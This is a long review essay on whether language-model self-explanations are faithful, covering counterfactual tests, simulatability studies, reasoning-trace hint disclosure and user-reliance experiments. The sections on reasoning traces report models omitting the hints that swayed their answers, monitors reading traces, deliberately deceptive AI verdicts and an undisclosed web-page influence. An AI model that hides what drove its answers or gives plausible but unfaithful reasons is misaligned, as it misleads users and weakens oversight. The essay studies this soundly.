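In ordinary text, we can't list every possible edit, so we can't know which is the smallest one that would change the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by a team based mainly at the University of Oxford, avoids this difficulty by using tasks with few enough possible inputs to list them all. In one task, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from only their age and education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible combinations. In the other two tasks, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of these has four features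 and fewer than 2,000 cases.

The team ran each model on every case, so they knew, for each one, the nearest case where the model gave the opposite answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual for every case, first of any size and then with the smallest possible change. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

With no restriction, the models usually proposed a change that worked. OpenAI's o3 did so every time, but its changes were much larger than necessary:

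| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, no restriction | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Smallest change found, no restriction | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Excess distance, asked for the smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change found, asked for it | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When o3 had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, it gave the largest one allowed in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This was a simple way to be right, but it is like telling the cyclist that the assistant would have recommended a hybrid if she had no train to catch, lived on the ground floor and had £10,000 to spend, which is true but doesn't tell her which of these mattered.

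When asked for the smallest change, the models often made edits too small to change their answers. Average validity on the income problem fell from 97% to 36%, and o3's validity on the three problems fell to around 40%. Across all problems, the models found the smallest working change 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any problem. The tiny excess distances in the third row of the table make the models look better than they were, because they cover only valid counterfactuals. A very small edit tends to work when the case was already near the boundary, where there is little room to overshoot.

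The team considered three possible reasons for the failures. When they put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid in all 50, which suggests that an unstable boundary was not the main problem. Difficulty measuring distance was not the main problem either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time.

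The most likely reason is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. The team read 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model compared the sizes of different edits correctly but never checked whether an edit would change its own answer. It often described the boundary as though it belonged to another model. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Standard training does little to teach this skill, because it rewards good answers but not accurate predictions of what the model would answer in a different conversation.

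Newer models may do better, although neither general ability nor longer reasoning consistently helped among these seven. The problems were also far simpler than a real conversation, which should have made the task easier. A chatbot could avoid the worst errors by rerunning the model with each proposed change before showing it to the user, but that would no longer test what the model can report about itself.

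### From one changed input to many

Most self-explanations state a reason without mentioning a particular change, and the reader works out what the reason implies for other inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", we would expect it to answer that penguins can too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a test called *counterfactual simulatability*, in which a person reads a model's answer and explanation and then predicts its answers to related questions.

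The paper's main example is the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that it isn't. The explanation was factually sound but gave the reader a false idea of how the model would answer a related question.

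An explanation gets two scores, and both count only the follow-up questions that it settles:

precision = share of those questions that the model answers as the reader expected

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose the assistant explains its choice of the folding bike by citing the peak train's rule, and we write ten altered messages. Eight still involve the peak train, so we expect the assistant to recommend a folding bike. The other two involve driving to work, where we can't predict the answer from the explanation, so we drop them. If the assistant recommends a folding bike in six of the eight, precision is 0.75. If those eight messages differ only in the name of the station, their average similarity might be 0.9 and generality only 0.1, so we would learn little from the explanation even if its precision were very high.

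Chen and colleagues had language models write the follow-up questions and hired people to judge what each explanation implied. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

These results are for 2023 models, but the study's finding about plausibility is still important. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanation, even though different people's plausibility ratings correlated at almost 0.4. Developers who train a model to write explanations that people approve of shouldn't expect those explanations to predict its behaviour any better.

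A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because the study didn't test how well people could predict the follow-up answers from the model's first answer alone. They might have predicted most of them correctly. The study did show that explanations affect predictions. When Chen and colleagues made the model justify an answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

### Explanations of generated text

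*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into separate points, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a paragraph of advice. If a model explains that a news summary should give the key event and include a quotation, the explanation applies to any new article that has both. Precision is the share of those points that appear in the model's summary of that article.

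They also tried medical advice, where each point in an explanation is either a detail about the patient or a recommendation. An explanation applies to a new patient if the new question includes every detail the explanation mentions, such as a runny nose that has lasted three months. Precision is the share of the explanation's recommendations that reappear in the new answer.

With GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. Explanations of summaries also applied to a wider range of inputs, with a generality of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.26 for medical advice. A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 found the same gap.

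Limpijankit and colleagues think this reflects the difference between a skill and a body of knowledge. A model can summarise most articles in the same way, but a small new detail can properly change medical advice. If a man has chest pain when he exercises, a model might suggest a longer warm-up. If he adds that he has started taking a supplement with a lot of caffeine, the model might tell him to stop taking the supplement. The first explanation may still have been faithful, even though it didn't cover the new detail.

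The gap may also be partly an artefact. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations into points correctly in 96% of the summary cases but only 57% of the medical ones. The instructions for summaries also told the model to describe its approach in general terms, which makes a broad explanation more likely. The high precision may not mean much either, because there was no comparison in which people predicted the output without seeing the explanation, and most news summaries mention the key event regardless of the explanation.

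### What people gained, and what model judges gained

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on StrategyQA. The volunteers first saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, and later saw GPT-4's explanation as well. Each time, they guessed yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

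Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Since the explanations always came second, the volunteers may also have improved through practice.

The explanations helped most when the follow-up question depended on a criterion they stated. One volunteer read that the US National School Lunch Program offers free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and applied this to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. The explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't discussed, for example by replacing the king of France with a president and asking whether he would visit Berlin. On these questions, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss.

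Explanations sometimes led people away from a correct guess. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of details that sound persuasive but don't determine the model's next answer.

Language models acting as judges seemed to benefit much more. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, by about 30 percentage points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. But the judges, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The weaker judge's results for one set of GPT-4's explanations and follow-up questions show how much this matters:

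| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The judge's overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but its accuracy when it made a guess rose by only 4. Most of the improvement came from guessing more often. If we had made it guess every time, and it had got half of the extra guesses right, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%. That 16-point gain is still well above the volunteers' gain. The judge also matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so its results are a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person.

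### How much of the help is about this particular model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the most favourable study so far, and was co-led by Harry Mayne, who also led the Oxford study of counterfactuals. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no decision about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, what the model would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two features. The similar cases came from real datasets, which avoided the odd combinations of features that random edits can produce.

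They measured the result as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 33%, because accuracy rises by 10 of a possible 30 points. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points before normalisation. Hong and Roth's volunteers had a normalised gain of about 5%.

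The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict the Oxford team's earlier one. A model might correctly explain that blood pressure weighed heavily in its decision, which would help someone predict its answer for a patient with a much lower reading. It could still be wrong about whether its answer changes at 110 or 130.

Despite the average gain, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5 to 15% of cases. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one (a 6% gain) and most on diabetes (43%).

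An explanation can help someone predict a model without revealing anything peculiar to that model, because it may just remind the reader how any competent system would approach the problem. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 family showed the largest difference of the five families, with a normalised gain of 35.9% from the models' own explanations and 31.7% from the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take the consistent difference across families as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the replacements still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

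*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found something similar with three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The judge's accuracy rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it read the model's step-by-step reasoning, but by only 3 to 4 points when it read a justification written after the answer. Much of the gain remained when the judge used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18 points for predicting those of the other two models.

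The large advantage for step-by-step reasoning is surprising, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their earlier study, had found one. The task may explain the advantage, since both questions concern the same passage and a long rationale can contain information relevant to the second. In one published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the rationale already includes the fact that the passage does not mention such an office, so a judge that reads it hardly needs to understand the model.

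The same study also tested explanations built from measured effects on the output. An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that influenced the answer most, and a fixed template quoted it. These explanations improved the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, more than the models' own justifications did. Reporting a single influential word had almost no effect. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution results as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

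### Do reasoning traces mention what drove the answer?

These tests all measure whether an explanation predicts other answers. We can also add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. This closely follows Lipton's Difference Condition. If a model answers B without the hint and A with it, the hint made the difference, and any accurate answer to "why A rather than B?" should include it.

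In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention what biased their answers. In one version, they gave the models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A), followed by a new question with a different correct answer. The models often switched to (A) and wrote plausible reasoning for it without mentioning the pattern. Across the biases tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

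Those models had not been trained to produce long reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that had. They inserted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning models mentioned the hints more often than ordinary models did, but still left them out of most of these traces.

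A trace may be a better record of a difficult calculation than of a hint's influence. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so its trace can omit the hint. Such omissions do not show that traces are mostly made up, because on hard problems the model may need the written steps to reach the answer at all. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that in such cases models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor that reads the trace.

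These tests are also becoming less useful because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in five of them, the estimated rate of disclosure is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. In the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores a planted hint might still fail to mention other influences that researchers didn't test.

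Mayne and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it needs no trick. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they gave the predictors the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. On average, traces contain useful information about how a model will behave, but a particular trace may omit the factor that decided the answer.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

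The cyclist might reply that she wants to know whether to buy the folding bike, not how the assistant works. If it tells her that the peak train carries only folding bikes, she can check with the train company, and the answer will be useful even if the rule had no effect on the recommendation. Her reply relies on Miller's distinction between a justification and an explanation, and it is a reasonable defence of much of what chatbots write.

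An explanation can be good evidence about the world even when it is poor evidence about the model, so researchers need separate tests for the two. The Casablanca answer supports this, because GPT-4's explanation gave a false impression of how it would answer the next question but contained claims that a reader could check before looking for a BLT. The lack of correlation between plausibility and precision is also consistent with this distinction.

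The defence partly holds even against Turpin and colleagues' planted biases. When a bias pushes a model to a wrong answer, its written reasoning must contain a false claim or a bad step, which a careful reader might find without knowing about the bias.

Checking a model's stated reasons is a much weaker safeguard when several answers are acceptable. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand of folding bike because it read a web page promoting that brand. Its stated reasons are that the bike folds, costs less than £900 and is light enough to carry upstairs. The user checks all three and finds that they are true. But they are also true of a better bike from another company, and the explanation gives her no reason to look for one. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the web page. Because she can check only the reasons she is given, even a thorough check won't reveal an influence that the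 assistant leaves out.

The defence also doesn't apply to users who want to know what the model will do next time. A clinic that uses a model to sort patients needs to know how the model will sort the next one, and a reason that is medically sound but played no part in the model's decision could mislead the staff.

A counterfactual such as "If the reading had been 110, I would have answered low risk" gives a doctor no medical fact to look up, so if it is wrong, it does not help her judge the diagnosis at all.

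## Do explanations make people better judges of an answer, or only readier to accept it?

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis has to decide whether to follow it, even if she never needs to predict the model's next answer. A helpful explanation would make her more likely to follow a right answer and less likely to follow a wrong one. But most chatbot explanations give only reasons for the answer, whether or not it is right. They could make her more likely to follow right and wrong answers alike, so a study has to measure the effect on each separately.

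### Two ways for acceptance to rise

Suppose people see many answers from an assistant, some right and some wrong, and accept or reject each one. We need two proportions:

H = share of the correct answers that people accept

F = share of the wrong answers that people accept

F is the rate of overreliance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines H and F into two further measures:

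d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero if they accept both equally often. The second, c, measures their general tendency to accept or reject answers. It is negative if they lean towards accepting and positive if they lean towards rejecting.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader and that she accepts it if its plausibility exceeds a threshold. If the plausibility of right answers and that of wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width,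 d′ is the distance between their middles, and c is the position of her threshold relative to the point halfway between them.

In an invented experiment, one group sees only the assistant's answers and another group also sees explanations:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| With explanation | 74% | 68% | 0.18 | −0.56 |

For the top row, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.54) is 0.100, so d′ is 0.153. With explanations, acceptance rose by 14 points for both correct and wrong answers. People became much readier to accept an answer, but their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones barely changed. An experimenter who tested only correct answers would miss this and might call the explanations a success.

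Subtracting F from H would have been enough here, since the gap is 6 points in both rows. The z function matters when rates are near 0% or 100%. If people accept 98% of right answers and 92% of wrong ones, the gap is still 6 points, but they reject wrong answers four times as often as right ones, and d′ is 0.65.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. If half of the assistant's answers are right, both invented groups make the correct decision 53% of the time. If 80% are right, the same values of H and F give 57% without explanations and 66% with them. The group with explanations scores better only because it accepts more answers from an assistant that is usually right, and it would score 80% by accepting everything. That may be a good policy when mistakes do little harm, but a person who accepts everything can't stop any of the assistant's errors.

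Trust questionnaires have a similar problem because they usually collect one rating of the whole system. That rating can rise because people accept more right answers, more wrong ones, or both, and it can rise even when their behaviour hasn't changed. Having people rate each answer separately is better, provided the researcher then compares the ratings of right answers with those of wrong ones.

### Explanations and sources for hard questions

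*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to work out all four measures. In the study, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers, and a fictional AI system called Theta recommended one. Theta was right half the time, which participants weren't told. Its response came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

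The percentages below are theirs, and the last two columns apply the formulas above to them.

| Theta's response | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed.

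Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, so d′ improved a little, but with 308 responses behind each percentage, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The drop in c is clearer, and it also appears when we add an explanation to a response that already has sources. Sources without an explanation, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points, lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and left c almost unchanged.

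An explanation can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different to them when the answer is wrong. The explanations Kim and colleagues tested did little for participants' judgement because they seemed about equally good in both cases. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification in a response 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was.

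Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask one about 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. Explanations also raised participants' confidence in their own final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When participants clicked, they accepted 82% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.57. When they had sources but didn't click, they accepted 75% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about zero. Clicking probably accounts for part of this difference, because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. They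 also spent about two minutes on each question instead of one. Links to irrelevant or invented pages would probably not have the same benefit.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so we also can't tell whether contradictions help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones or just make them suspicious of every answer.

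### Does more persuasive writing make things worse?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it had been correct.

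Participants relied on the model most when the explanation was neutral, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. So explanations can increase reliance without exaggerated language, and asking a model to write in a neutral tone won't prevent that increase.

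Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study could have missed a small gain. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time, so if explanations had raised H and F by 5 points each, accuracy should have risen by only about 2 points (70% of 5, minus 30% of 5). That would be hard to detect with 40 people in each condition. When Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that reliance on wrong ones had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. If that pattern is real, the explanations made people slightly worse at telling the two apart. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

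Participants received feedback after every decision, which should have taught them that the model was often wrong. This makes their increased reliance more worrying, because most chatbot users get no such feedback. Marusich and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence and found that people who read an explanation tend to overestimate the model's accuracy. The length of the explanation may contribute. Kim and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that people favour longer, more detailed explanations, and one of their interviewees said they could rely more on ChatGPT's answer when it gave more explanation.

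The content of an explanation does affect readers, however. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged true and false news headlines, then saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately deceptive. Deceptive verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation than when they were just "true" or "false". But the effect was weaker when the explanation was logically invalid, for instance because it had nothing to do with the headline. This agrees with the result for the contradictory explanations about Brazil. People notice some bad reasoning, but wrong answers often come with reasoning that looks sound.

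### Screening ideas for a competition

People might take more care over decisions that affect somebody. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, another saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

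The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. Evaluators were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea. Lane and colleagues attribute this to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria. Evaluators may have relied on a coherent rationale instead of checking the recommendation themselves.

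Accounts of the experiment differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than the people working alone, and the rationales added nothing to that improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, so the rationales seem to have cancelled the benefit. In both versions, the rationales raised compliance without raising the quality of decisions.

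Wright also reports that rationales led to many more *false negatives*, ideas that evaluators rejected although an independent expert panel thought they should advance. In other words, the rationales raised F for recommendations to reject. The panel's judgment is a reasonable standard, but it could be wrong, since nobody yet knows which of the early-stage ideas would have succeeded.

A false negative would also go unnoticed outside an experiment. Later judges can still turn down a weak idea that evaluators wrongly passed, but a strong idea they wrongly rejected gets no further review, and the rationale on file makes the rejection look justified.

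### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Reasoning traces might seem more useful than a paragraph of justification, because even an unfaithful trace shows intermediate steps that a reader could check for mistakes.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in the American law school admission test, along with a chatbot they could consult. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw its answers with a summary of the reasoning trace, and a third saw a full trace before the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right exactly half the time, so a participant who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10.

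| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised people's trust but not their scores. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any kind of trace would help people solve more problems, but the group with full traces did significantly worse than the others.

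We can't conclude that the length of the traces caused this, because the third group's conditions differed in two other ways. Its traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups' answers and summaries came from GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available. The third group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The two models were equally accurate on these ten problems, but one may have written clearer reasoning. The comparison between answers and summaries is cleaner because GPT-5 produced both.

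The table doesn't show whether people who saw summaries accepted more of the chatbot's answers. When a system is right half the time, accepting more answers across the board gains about as many points as it loses, so an unchanged score could mean either that people accepted more answers or that their behaviour didn't change. We would need H and F to tell which happened. Fernandes and colleagues report a measure they call discrimination, but it measures how much more confident people were in their own correct answers than in their own wrong ones. The gap was about 5 to 7 points out of 100 in every group, and neither kind of trace widened it.

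People overestimated their scores by 1.7 problems when they saw only answers and by 2.4 when they saw full traces. Their estimates were almost unrelated to how well they had done (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). Fernandes and colleagues found that the overestimation was associated with how pleasant people found the system to use, rather than with how much they trusted it. They suggest that people mistake ease of reading for understanding.

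If that is right, making traces more readable could make the problem worse. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated the long traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as harder to follow and more tiring than summaries of them. This gives developers a good reason to show summaries, but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment the summaries did not make people better at solving the problems.

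### An explanation that admits a weakness

The most encouraging result comes from *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), in which people saw explanations of both answers they were comparing. The study looked at retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one designed to be better than the other. The weaker answer covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory with no documents behind it. Workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the explanations.

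The explanations truthfully described the answers' faults, naming any topic an answer had left out and identifying answers the model had written from memory as having no traceable origin. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

A general readiness to accept answers can't explain this change, because workers were comparing two answers and it would have helped the weaker one as much as the better one. So the explanations helped people tell good answers from bad, which those in the other experiments mostly failed to do.

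The effect may well be smaller in practice. The explanation was close to an instruction about which answer to choose, and workers saw it right after making the same choice without it, so some may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The workers said which answer they trusted but did not have to act on it.

Even with these hints, workers did not favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Their comments show that they often liked the weaker one because it was clearer or gave practical examples. They also tended to dismiss sources when a question was a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

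A real system could give some of these warnings. For example, it can accurately report whether it retrieved any documents before writing an answer. But retrieval doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a system can be right without it, so the warning is only a rough guide to accuracy. In Łajewska and Balog's experiment, the warning always pointed to the weaker answer because they had built the pairs that way.

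### Can an explanation make an answer cheaper to check?

The opposing view is that explanations help if they let people check an answer with less effort. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) summarises the argument. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation helps only when it lets the user verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) add that people will verify only when the effort is low enough. On this view, people who accept an answer without checking it may have sensibly decided that checking would take more effort than it was worth.

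We can write that decision as a simple rule. A user should check an answer if

*p* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that it is wrong, *L* is what she would lose by following a wrong answer, and *k* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the cyclist would lose £300 if she bought the wrong bike and had to sell it, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant's advice is wrong. Checking the advice is then worth up to £30 of her time and effort. Comparing every bike on the market would take more than that, so she doesn't check. If the assistant explains that the peak train carries only folding bikes, checking becomes worthwhile, because she can test that claim with a phone call that takes perhaps £5 worth of time and effort.

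But the same explanation can change *p*. If it is so convincing that she now puts the chance of an error at 1%, a check is worth only £3 and she won't make the call. So an explanation can make an answer easier to check and still lead people to check less. This would explain why so few of Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources that were one click away. They clicked slightly less often when the response also included an explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant.

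The effort needed to check an answer accounts for several of the results above. An explanation of a fact about Brazil adds more facts, and a reader who doesn't know the country's population can't check those either. A link to the World Factbook lets her check. The contradiction between 213 million and 430 million is even easier to check, since she only needs to divide one number by the other, and acceptance fell when that contradiction was present. In the screening experiment, a rationale could not give evaluators a quick way to find out whether an unproven idea would work.

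Logic problems fit the argument less well. A summary of the reasoning didn't help, even though everything needed to check the answer was on the page. Perhaps testing each step of someone else's reasoning takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch. But unless researchers measure the effort of checking before the experiment, they can use the argument to explain any result by saying afterwards that checking was easy or hard.

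Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of a trace affects how easily people find a mistake in it. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants judged one problem in all six formats and tried to identify the faulty step, if there was one. Four of the formats are below.

| Format of the reasoning | Participants who liked it best | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a sound solution |
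|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Readers of plain steps found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling errors from correct work, not just more suspicious. Readers who saw the solution broken into smaller problems found errors almost as often, but they also reported more errors that weren't there. Yet when Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the smaller problems.

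Each participant judged each format once, and roughly half of the solutions contained planted errors, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably only the difference between two people and five. The errors were also ones a reader could find without outside knowledge, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the question. The results support the argument about the effort of checking where a mistake is visible in the text, but they don't show whether it holds for a false statement that sounds normal.

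Some readers may also be more willing than others to make the effort. *Graphionale* (2026) compared written rationales with the same kind of reasoning drawn as a graph, and measured participants' *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. On verbal reasoning problems, graphs reduced over-trust by about 20 percentage points among people who scored high on this measure, but made no reliable difference for the rest. The people who benefited rated the graphs as less usable and less helpful than text.

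Part of that benefit may be a change in c. Across the whole study, the graphs reduced over-trust more in people who enjoyed thinking hard, but also increased their under-trust more. Someone who rejects more wrong answers and more right ones has become stricter, but not necessarily a better judge. On visual problems, graphs made people's trust less accurate regardless of how much they enjoyed thinking hard.

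In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) ran experiments in which participants acted as lenders and used an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. In one experiment, explanations complemented information that only the participant had and made decisions more accurate, but participants undervalued them. This is evidence that explanations can improve judgement. But designers can't identify the useful ones by asking people what they want, because people may turn down an explanation that helps them and, as in Lim and colleagues' study, prefer one that doesn't.

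For most chatbot answers, the hardest part of checking may be working out what to check. A one-sided explanation of the folding bike gives the cyclist three or four reasons, all presented as sound, so she has to guess which one might be wrong. Łajewska and Balog's explanations removed that difficulty by identifying the weak point, but this was possible only because the researchers knew which answer was weaker. A for-and-against explanation is meant to identify the weak point before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

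## Does seeing the case for and against an answer help people catch errors?

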